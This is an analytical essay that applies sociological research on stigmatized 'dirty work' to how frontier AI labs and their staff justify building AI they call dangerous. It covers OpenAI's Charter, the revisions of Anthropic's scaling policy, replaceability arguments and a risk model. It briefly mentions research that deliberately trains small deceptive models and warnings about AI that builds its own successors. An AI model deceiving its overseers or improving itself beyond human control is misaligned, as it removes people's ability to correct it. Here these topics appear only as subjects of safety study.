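# How frontier AI companies and their staff justify building a technology they call dangerous

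## What is dirty work, and does building frontier AI count as it?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of several of these companies say the technology they build could kill very large numbers of people. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built more capable models.

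Some people who build frontier AI say that the most safety-minded people should lead its development. Others say that the technology is coming whoever builds it, or that a rival would build it with less care, and some take comfort in their company's safety researchers. A justification narrative is a shared account like these, true or not, of why a group's work is right or at least better than the alternative.

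Sociologists use the term "dirty work" for jobs that a society regards as physically, socially or morally tainted, such as those of prison guards, debt collectors, embalmers and strippers. Since the 1950s, they have studied how people in these jobs see themselves. Whether AI research counts as dirty work is less obvious than it may look, and the answer affects how much of the older research applies to it.

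### A puzzle about self-respect

People take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, including their occupation. Yet most embalmers don't seem to think poorly of themselves, even though society looks down on them. Ashforth and Kreiner (1999), in *How can you do it?*, argued that the stigma itself helps explain this. Contempt from outside draws the members of an occupation closer together, and they develop a strong workplace culture, which supplies ways of thinking about the job that make the contempt hurt less. An embalmer can then adopt a defence that colleagues already share instead of having to invent one alone.

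Tracy and Scott (2006), in *Sexuality, Masculinity, and Taint Management Among Firefighters and Correctional Officers*, reviewed earlier research and agreed that most of it finds reasonably high pride among dirty workers. But many of those studies followed men in jobs that reward toughness. Campus security officers and strippers had more trouble taking pride in their work.

Pride can also hide the strain of stigmatized work. The University of Cincinnati's *Job stigma bringing you down?* (2025) reports that workers in stigmatized jobs are more prone to emotional exhaustion, a form of burnout. According to Safety+Health's *Shaking off perceptions of ‘dirty work’ can aid employee well-being*, the researchers surveyed 250 workers in the United States and Britain who all said they considered their own work dirty. The survey therefore excluded anyone whose defences work so well that the job no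 longer seems dirty to them, so its finding of exhaustion is compatible with other workers in stigmatized jobs taking pride in what they do.

### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist Everett Hughes coined the term "dirty work" in 1951 for duties that other people find disgusting, degrading or morally insulting. His best-known essay on the subject, "Good People and Dirty Work" (Hughes, 1962), began as a public lecture at McGill University, given shortly after a long visit to western Germany in 1948. The journalist Eyal Press (2021) traces the essay to conversations Hughes had there about the atrocities of the Nazi era. The "good people" were those who had not committed them. As the New Statesman (2021) summarizes the argument, every society depends on some of its members to do things that the rest find unethical, and the rest look the other way to avoid feeling responsible.

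Later scholars kept the term but mostly stopped accusing bystanders and studied how workers cope. Their studies now cover dentists and exterminators as well as executioners, so calling a job dirty work does not liken it to mass murder.

Taint comes in three kinds. Physical taint attaches to dangerous work and to work with garbage, corpses or bodily fluids. Social taint attaches to jobs that involve regular contact with a stigmatized group, such as prison officer, or that put the worker in a servile position, such as maid. Moral taint attaches to work that people consider sinful or morally doubtful, such as pawnbroking, or that relies on wrongful methods such as deception. One job can carry all three, as Grandy (2008) argues of exotic dancing in *Managing spoiled identities*.

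The taint attached to work can vary with who does it and when. Ashforth and Kreiner's *Contextualizing Dirty Work* retells an old hospital study in which the morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on. People probably associated blood on the attendant with death and blood on a surgeon with saving a life. Moral taint varies even more. Actors, shopkeepers and moneylenders were all once considered morally tainted. A "critical mass" of observers is enough to sustain the stereotype that a job is dirty, even if others disagree, which will matter for AI.

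Moral taint is also harder to live down than the other kinds. *Moral or Dirty Leadership* (Bouwmeester and Kok, 2018), a study of Dutch management consultants, describes a "necessity shield" that protects physically and socially tainted work. People forgive the garbage collector, for example, because somebody has to collect the garbage. In morally tainted work, the public sees more evil than necessity and assumes that the worker could have done otherwise. It also blames people more the more choice they have, so the chief executive of a tobacco company may well attract more contempt than a worker on the factory floor.

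### The defences

Three of the defences that Ashforth and Kreiner describe change the meaning of the work.

Reframing gives the tainted part of the work a new meaning, either by attaching a worthy purpose to it or by denying that it is wrong. Pawnbrokers reframe their work by describing themselves as a source of relief for people short of money.

Recalibrating leaves the purpose alone and changes the standard of measurement, so that the objectionable part seems smaller or more acceptable. The dogcatchers in HR Salon's *Somebody Has to Do It*, an article on the pair's later research, come close to it. They put the weight on the bites and the rabies they prevent, and on that scale the unpleasantness of catching dogs counts for little. (In practice the line between this and reframing is blurry, and a single sentence from a worker can do both.)

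Refocusing moves attention away from objections to the work without answering them. Tracy and Scott mention crime scene investigators who gloat about their high pay and unusual schedules.

The remaining two defences are selective comparison and discounting critics. Selective comparison means judging one's own group against others chosen because they look worse. Grandy collected the stories of 21 dancers at a chain of British "gentlemen's clubs" and found that they projected disgust onto customers, other dancers and other clubs. They ranked dancers by their motives and type of dancing, and ranked clubs too, which made their own position easier to bear. Discounting critics means giving less weight to what outsiders think. Police officers, for example, picture a "thin blue line" separating those who understand the job from the public, whose opinions count for less.

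These headings describe what a belief does for the person who holds it, so placing a claim under one of them does not show whether it is true. Some of the claims are true. Pawnbrokers do lend to people whom banks turn away, and dogcatchers do prevent rabies. Bouwmeester and Kok warn that the public may take such talk for moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-condemnation, and sometimes the public will be right.

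### What managers said

The 1999 paper was theoretical and drew on other people's fieldwork. For the follow-up, *Normalizing dirty work* (2007), Ashforth, Kreiner and two colleagues interviewed managers from 18 dirty occupations, 54 managers in all according to HR Salon. The interviews were exploratory and semistructured, meaning that an interviewer brings a list of topics and follows up on the answers. Managers were suitable informants because they tend to have more experience than frontline staff, and because they teach newcomers how to interpret the job and deal with outsiders' attitudes.

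The study's central term is "normalizing", which means actively countering the taint or making it less noticeable. The researchers found four kinds of practice. The most familiar is occupational ideology, which covers reframing, recalibrating and refocusing. A manager of debt collectors, for example, said that collectors are there to help customers, not to harass them. The second is social buffers, the people, usually colleagues, who affirm the worth of the work and share the experience of doing it. The third is confronting clients and the public directly, like the chauffeur who refuses to let a client treat him as a servant, or the car salesman who goes out of his way to be honest. The fourth is a varied group of defensive tactics. One janitor prefers the night shift because he never meets the building's occupants. Other defensive tactics are gallows humour, comparison with worse jobs, blaming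 the clients, and "condemning condemners", which means turning criticism back on the critic.

Thirty-nine of the 54 managers said that society misunderstands their occupation, but that claim fits the AI case poorly.

Managers described their own and their staff's practices to researchers who had come to ask about stigma. Such interviews can show that the practices exist and what they sound like, but not that they raise anyone's self-esteem or that staff believe what their managers tell them.

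*Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* (2006), by Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss, extended the theory beyond the most intensely stigmatized jobs. Stigma varies in breadth, roughly how much of the work it touches, and in depth, how intense it is. Stigma that is both broad and deep, as it is for embalmers and prison guards, counts as pervasive and is likely to produce ambivalence. The worker wants to defend the occupation but has also partly absorbed society's view of it. This usefully corrects the 1999 account, in which workgroup culture more or less overcomes the stigma. Some stigmatized workers identify with the job, others distance themselves from it, and many do both.

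How well the defences work also depends on the respected images that the wider society makes available to workers. Tracy and Scott compared firefighters with prison officers, who both deal with people whom society shuns and use similar techniques to handle the problems this creates. Firefighters were seen as heroes, while the officers called themselves "the scum of law enforcement". In a 1990s survey of occupational prestige, firefighters scored 53 and prison officers 40, on a scale that ran from 19 to 76. Tracy and Scott attributed much of the difference to images, such as masculine heroism, that firefighters can draw on and prison officers can't. Workers with high prestige have better images to draw on from the start.

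Bankers after the 2008 financial crisis are probably a better comparison for AI researchers than pawnbrokers are, since they too have money, education and status. Bouwmeester and Kok cite a study of retail bankers who most often responded to criticism by blaming other groups. They add that people with enough power over their work can also respond by changing what they do, a possibility that older research neglects. They interviewed 12 consulting managers, and one junior colleague of each, about the punishing hours for which outsiders criticize the profession. The managers normalized the hours in the usual ways, but they also introduced talks about performance after every project and extra time off after intense stretches. Bouwmeester and Kok admit that a firm can use the same measures to squeeze out more performance.

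### Does frontier AI fit?

If building frontier AI counts as dirty work, it does so on moral grounds, because training a language model is not physically dirty in the way sewer work is, and AI researchers don't serve a stigmatized clientele.

Some people do condemn it in exactly those terms. In online debates among people who fear an AI catastrophe, a few argue that warnings about the technology are unconvincing unless those who give them also condemn the people building it. One contributor reasons that critics can't take away the salaries or stock but can lower the prestige of the job, and would extend the stigma to safety staff inside the companies. Other participants would limit the stigma to frontier development rather than apply it to everyone connected to it. Still others would call the work evil but not the workers, because calling people evil closes off conversation and most of those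 involved are probably not bad in general. One of the targets, an OpenAI employee who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that they doubted the tactic would work.

These exchanges are evidence that a stigma exists but has not spread very far, since nobody needs to campaign for contempt toward a job that everyone already despises. The campaigner complained that too many worried people still treat lab staff as members of the tribe, as friends, housemates and old schoolmates. That closeness makes criticism harder to dismiss. Police officers can tell themselves that the public doesn't understand policing, but an AI researcher can't as easily say that about a former colleague with the same technical training.

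High pay and prestige are weak grounds for excluding AI work from dirty work. Ashforth and Kreiner list defence attorneys and lobbyists among high-prestige dirty workers, and claim only that taint makes an occupation somewhat less prestigious than it would otherwise be. *My Work Is Meaningless*, a study of stigma in high-prestige occupations, describes a scheme that combines each of the three taints with two levels of prestige, so it includes a category for prestigious but morally tainted work. Prestige does change which defences are available, because workers can more easily refocus on craft and pay when the craft is admired and the pay is very high.

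The better objection is that many outsiders don't see any taint. To them a job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind is a good job. Opinion polls on AI are limited evidence here, because worry about AI is a judgement about a technology. Dirty work requires a judgement about the people who make it, like the reaction quoted in Ashforth and Kreiner's title, "How Can You Do It?" Someone can fear AI, use it daily and still be pleased when a relative gets hired to build it.

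Public attitudes toward AI work could change. Ashforth and Kreiner note that the recession of 2007–09 brought stigma on investment bankers, and that the attacks of September 11, 2001 reduced it for firefighters. A serious accident that the public traced to a frontier lab could stigmatize AI researchers within a month, even though years of argument have not.

The source of the accusation has no real parallel in the older cases. Ordinarily outsiders make the charge and the workers dispute it. In AI, the heads of the companies have themselves put their names to the gravest claim anyone makes about the work, that it might contribute to human extinction. This makes two of the standard defences awkward. A lab employee can't easily deny that the harm is possible, or say, as those 39 managers did, that the critics have misunderstood, because the critics are repeating what the company heads have said.

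The 2023 statement, however, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, not that building AI is wrong. The company heads accept the critics' premise that the risk exists but reject the conclusion that they shouldn't build AI. The dispute is over whether that conclusion follows. Somebody who thinks that extinction is possible may also think that the right response is to build carefully, and the existence of the risk doesn't refute that.

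Admitting the danger may even raise the standing of the work, because a technology that could end the world is an important one to work on. Firefighters similarly treat the danger of their job as a badge of honour. But they chose that danger and it falls mainly on them, whereas the danger described in the 2023 statement falls on everybody.

Frontier AI work, then, is probably best described as carrying a contested moral taint, which a minority, including some people close to the staff, consider severe and many others consider faint or absent. The taint can extend beyond a company's researchers. Ashforth and Kreiner give the example of a receptionist at a bail bond agency, who has to answer some of the same questions as the bondsmen ("how can you work there?"), and a lab's recruiters and accountants may be in her position.

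The research on dirty work is useful here even though people disagree about whether building AI is tainted, because workers need an answer once someone whose opinion they value has asked. But a contested stigma isn't enough to support the full causal account. In Ashforth and Kreiner's version, the stigma comes first and workers then draw a defence from their culture, which is plausible for someone who took a prison job because there was little else. AI researchers have plenty of other offers, and some joined because they already accepted the argument for building AI carefully. Their justification can't have begun as a defence against the stigma of a job they didn't yet have, though it may well have become one since.

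The evidence below comes from public essays, interviews, open letters and resignation posts. These may differ from what employees privately believe, since they have lawyers, colleagues and stock to think about when they write. Those who speak up are also not typical of the thousands who don't. Most of the record concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff write about these questions far more than people at Meta or xAI do, so patterns at those two companies may not hold across the industry.

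## How does a safety mission justify building what it warns of?

Researchers who accepted the case for building AI carefully before they joined a lab could have found it in documents that the companies published. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the fullest versions. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. AI that equals or outperforms people at most intellectual work may arrive soon, and it could cause a catastrophe.
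2. The size of that danger depends on how developers build the technology and how governments oversee it.
3. A developer that cares about safety can reduce the danger for everyone, but only from a position at or near the frontier.
4. Such a developer reduces the danger by more than it adds by speeding up the field.

The argument also depends on the claim that others would build the technology anyway. Many of the labs' critics accept the first premise but dispute the others.

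### What the companies wrote

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it had to be at the cutting edge of building such systems because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company that only wanted to win would have no reason to make this promise, so it was some evidence that OpenAI put its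 mission ahead of ambition. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and that it didn't know how hard the problem would turn out to be. It described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are nearly enough. In intermediate ones, a large scientific effort can prevent a catastrophe. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI, so Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". The justification therefore included a condition under which building would be wrong. Anthropic has since called its position "a calculated bet" in the constitution it wrote for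 its Claude models.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is a one-line mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The word "responsibly" implies the second premise, that how people build AI makes a difference, but the line contains no argument for the rest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends that second premise at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that developers can change the odds of disaster through training, testing, safeguards and a willingness to hold a model back, though people sometimes talk as if those odds were fixed. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic was less confident in *Core views*, which left open whether such choices existed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it. A careful builder is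 much better than a careless one if competent operations and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe, but the outcome may be the same with either if the problem is far harder than that.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic's *Core views* gave several reasons for doing safety research on large models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps correct its own answers using a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require working with them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reported that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

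This argument has considerable merit. A researcher can't find out whether a filter stops a model from helping with a biological weapon unless the model knows enough biology to help. But *Core views* also describes useful work on small models. Anthropic used small language models in its early research on interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. The company also planned to deliberately train small models to have deceptive tendencies, because doing this with highly capable models would be dangerous.

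Safety researchers may also need access to frontier models without needing to build them. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR learned this without training a model of its own, but it depended on Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of the report. Anthropic can fairly answer that outsiders get this kind of access only where a lab is willing to give it. That is a reason to want at least one such lab at the frontier, but it does less to justify each additional company that joins.

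### The race to the top

Amodei calls the second way of reducing the danger the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company with high safety standards pushes its rivals to adopt them. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

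Outsiders can't check those conversations, but the response to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, is public. The RSP sets out which safeguards Anthropic's models need as they grow more capable. In a post reviewing the policy, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. The order of events fits the theory. But governments were already asking companies for such policies, notably before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic probably sped up a change that was partly under way.

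In *Anthropic*, an undated note on *Core views*, the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. The spread of these frameworks is at least a partial answer. It is harder to answer his second objection, that the company's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate that *Core views* didn't discuss.

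Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better safety practices. That would be a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

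Anthropic once acted on this worry. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't offer it to the public until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By 2026, Amodei was writing about the company's "commercial lead". Judging the fourth premise would require knowing how much faster OpenAI, Google and the others have moved because Anthropic exists, and METR's finding concerns only Anthropic's own speed.

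### Does leading bring influence over policy?

A company at the frontier sees dangerous capabilities early, so it can bring governments evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic built this hope into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When a model reached an important threshold, such as the ability to help produce a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add safeguards and use what it had learned to press other companies and governments to act.

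By Anthropic's own account, this mostly didn't work. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company also found that safety had won little support from the federal government, which had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

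State laws and Anthropic's access to legislators are better evidence of influence, but a company can use that access to limit state laws as well as to support them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replied with a list that included the company's support for California's SB 53 and for export controls on chips. In his November essay, he argued that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further. On this evidence, Anthropic does have influence, and outsiders have reason to watch how the company uses it.

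### A purpose older than the work

Researchers who study dirty work would call all this reframing, because a safety mission gives a worthy purpose to work that might otherwise look reckless.

The labs' stated mission largely came before their business, whereas pawnbrokers had their trade before they had a flattering description of it. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, that he was working on its risks by 2016, and that the question of whether to be in the field at all haunted him. This is his own recollection, and he has a company to defend, but the research paper he links to does date from 2016. OpenAI wrote its Charter more than four years before ChatGPT made the company famous.

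Still, a company that starts with a sincere mission can loosen its idea of what the mission requires whenever the requirements become hard to meet, until whatever the company is doing counts as serving the mission. Checking whether this has happened requires looking at cases where the mission and the work conflicted. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten commitments that bear on such cases.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

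Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was strict on paper. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates its commitment that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The commitment didn't depend on what rivals did. The safeguards were grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), of which ASL-3 was the first demanding one.

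Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes.

| Version | In effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible safeguards; longer interval between full evaluations |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
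| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; separates Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern Anthropic, can request external review of risk reports |
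| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Some of these changes tightened the policy, and several corrected rules that had worked badly. Anthropic also took the early versions seriously enough to report small breaches. Its page of policy updates still lists a round of evaluations that the company finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

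Version 2.2 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people misusing one. The argument is sensible, but outsiders could also see the change as recalibration, because Anthropic changed the standard at about the time it had to meet it.

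Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic gave up the idea that it would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It described this as a response to a collective action problem, since what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single firm, citing a RAND report that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

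Some promises in the new structure depend on competitors. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a "significant lead". If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay if it has to. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival without strong safety measures, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

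Calvin reads version 3 as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. GovAI is more sympathetic and prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that keeps a promise it can't honour. But it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would be the opposite of a race to the top.

Anthropic thinks a lone pause would do the least good in a close race. Critics think the 2023 promise was most valuable in that situation, because keeping it would have required a sacrifice and might have jolted governments into acting. Anthropic's position conflicts somewhat with the race to the top, which depends on rivals copying a good example. The two can be reconciled if rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework, but not those that require a lot, such as stopping. In that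 case, the race to the top can't be relied on for the more demanding measures, which may be the ones that matter most.

The new policy was soon tested. One of its thresholds is met if the company observes or expects AI to be speeding up AI research enough to roughly double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the American securities regulator on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The promise to delay probably still doesn't bind the company, because it requires clear evidence that competitors are well behind, and the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

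Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay counts in the company's favour, since it was costly and the written policy didn't clearly require it. But Anthropic set the delay's length and terms itself, which makes it a weaker safeguard than a promise that binds the company even when it would rather continue.

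### How OpenAI's promises changed

OpenAI's promise to step aside has faded more quietly. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise, though the old Charter containing it was still on the company's website in June. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that the new text puts much more weight on the economic benefits of AI.

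Altman had offered a reason of sorts on his blog that month. He wrote that AGI is like a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. If he is right, helping one careful project reach AGI first no longer looks safe. But the old promise to help such a project was the part of the Charter that could have forced OpenAI to give up the race, and the new reasoning does not require a comparable sacrifice.

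OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission, as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. This change drew more attention than it deserves. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the deletion to the 2024 version, which was cut to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain "safely" either and dealt with safety in separate commitments. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's aims have changed, weaker than the missing promise.

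### Is the talk of danger just marketing?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems AI labs were building. He thought people should see these systems more as mysterious creatures than as predictable machines. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation in its own favour, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Others make the simpler charge that companies advertise how powerful their products are by warning that these products could end the world.

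Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, though a law that binds only large developers can still benefit the one that finds it easiest to obey. Amodei was also writing about AI risk years before he had a chatbot to sell, which counts against the cynical reading. And some of what Anthropic has done in the name of safety was expensive. Amodei's list includes delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about the company, accepts that the items on it came at a substantial cost.

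Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic also told prospective investors that AI could threaten humanity's existence, in a setting where advertising would be out of place. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because securities law gives a company good reason to list every risk it can think of.

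Safety does bring Anthropic commercial benefits, as Amodei acknowledges when he describes recruits who chose the company for its responsible practices. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, and many academics with no AI company to promote signed the same 2023 statement on extinction. The marketing objection is stronger against the companies' claims about themselves. A reader can have independent reasons to take the danger seriously and still discount a company's assurance that it is the one to trust with it.

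### Does a careful builder make building respectable?

This objection grants that the safety-minded builders are sincere and holds that their sincerity is part of the problem, because it may make dangerous work look respectable. An onlooker may conclude that if people who fear AI are willing to build it, building it can't be so bad. A graduate who would be ashamed to join a reckless company can join a careful one and do much the same work. Investors and legislators may be reassured in the same way.

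Amodei's recruitment story can support both this objection and the race to the top. Many of his recruits came because of a responsible practice. Some would otherwise have gone to a rival, so Anthropic changed only where they worked. Others might have stayed out of frontier AI, in which case Anthropic added to the number of people building it. His account doesn't separate the two groups.

Rivals can also look responsible by publishing a safety framework, whether or not they mean to follow it. Amodei wants the law to require risk reports, but Mowshowitz sees a similar problem with them, because he can't see how to specify one that Meta or xAI would find hard to game.

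Defenders of the labs can reply that plenty of outsiders always considered frontier AI respectable, and that a boycott by a few worried researchers wouldn't have changed that. Warnings are also more credible when they come from insiders. When Amodei asks for a law that would let regulators block the training of a dangerous model, nobody can accuse him of not understanding the technology, and politicians can't ignore the request as easily as they could if it came only from outside critics.

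Both effects are probably real, and there is little evidence about which is larger. A careful company gives the others less cover if it says clearly when building would be wrong and then acts on it. Anthropic did the first part in *Core views*, and in November 2026 Amodei repeated that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and in its biology tests the evidence has already stayed ambiguous for a long time while the models kept improving.

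## Does "someone else will build it" justify joining the race?

A company that feared its own technology and had no competitors could choose not to build it. A safety mission justifies building it only if others would build it anyway, so the companies also rely on the replaceability claim, which is that if they did not do this work, someone else would, and their abstaining would change little.

The weak version of this claim is that a replacement would do the work about as well, so taking part makes no difference. The strong version is that the replacement would do it worse, so taking part does some good. Boris Johnson used the strong version as British foreign secretary in October 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He told them that other Western countries would happily fill the gap with fewer scruples. Falk, Neuber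 and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, suspect that arguments like his are often mere excuses, though Johnson may still have been right about the other sellers.

### Workers, companies and countries

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, said he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This is the weak version of the argument. Hinton called it an excuse, and he was looking back on research he had already done.

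If an engineer turns down a job at OpenAI, the company will hire the next candidate, so the decision matters only to the extent that the engineer would have added more than that person. For most applicants, the difference is probably small. It is larger for the few researchers whom labs pay many millions of dollars, since a company that thought them easy to replace would offer less.

Companies tend to use the strong version of this argument. In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI systems that could design and train their own successors. Anthropic warned in it that if only some developers slowed down, the least cautious ones could catch up. In a sentence quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but it didn't offer to do so first. The headline on Nolan (2026),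 *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, went further and described the company as urging a global pause.

OpenAI's ability to replace an engineer who leaves is also no evidence that another company would take OpenAI's place, because a company that closes leaves no post to fill. If Anthropic closed, many of its staff, customers and investors would move to rivals, but some would leave the field, so the rivals would replace only part of its work.

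When the argument is about countries, the rival is usually China. Sam Altman argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world would get either AI led by the United States and its allies or authoritarian AI, with no third option. Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that democracies needed better models than China's, and that controls on chip exports were the way to keep the lead. Countries have an option that companies and workers mostly lack, because governments can negotiate treaties with their rivals and inspect each other's facilities.

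### What joining has to achieve

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe depends on which developer leads when AI becomes powerful enough to cause one. If a company stays out, that chance is r_them, the risk when the others lead. If it joins, it gains a chance s of leading in their place, with a risk of r_us. Its arrival also makes the race faster, which adds a to the risk whoever leads. The total risk after joining is

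s × r_us + (1 − s) × r_them + a

and this is lower than r_them only if

s × (r_them − r_us) > a.

In an invented example, a company that joins gains a 40% chance of leading, so s = 0.4. The risk is 20% if the others lead and 10% if the company does. The left side is then 0.4 × (20 − 10), or 4 percentage points, so joining lowers the overall risk if the faster race adds less than 4 points.

The weak version of the claim always fails this test. If the replacement would be just as careful, joining adds no safety, so any acceleration makes it harmful. "Someone else would have done it" can at best show that a person did no damage. To justify joining, a company has to show that it is more careful than the others and that the benefit of this extra care outweighs the harm of the speed it adds.

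The result also depends on how accurately the company estimates its own risk. Suppose the faster race adds 3 points, so the company expects joining to cut the total from 20% to 19%. If its own risk is really 15% rather than the 10% it assumed, the benefit of leading shrinks from 4 points to 2, and joining raises the total to 21%. Overestimating the other companies' risk has the same effect, because the formula uses only the difference between their risk and its own.

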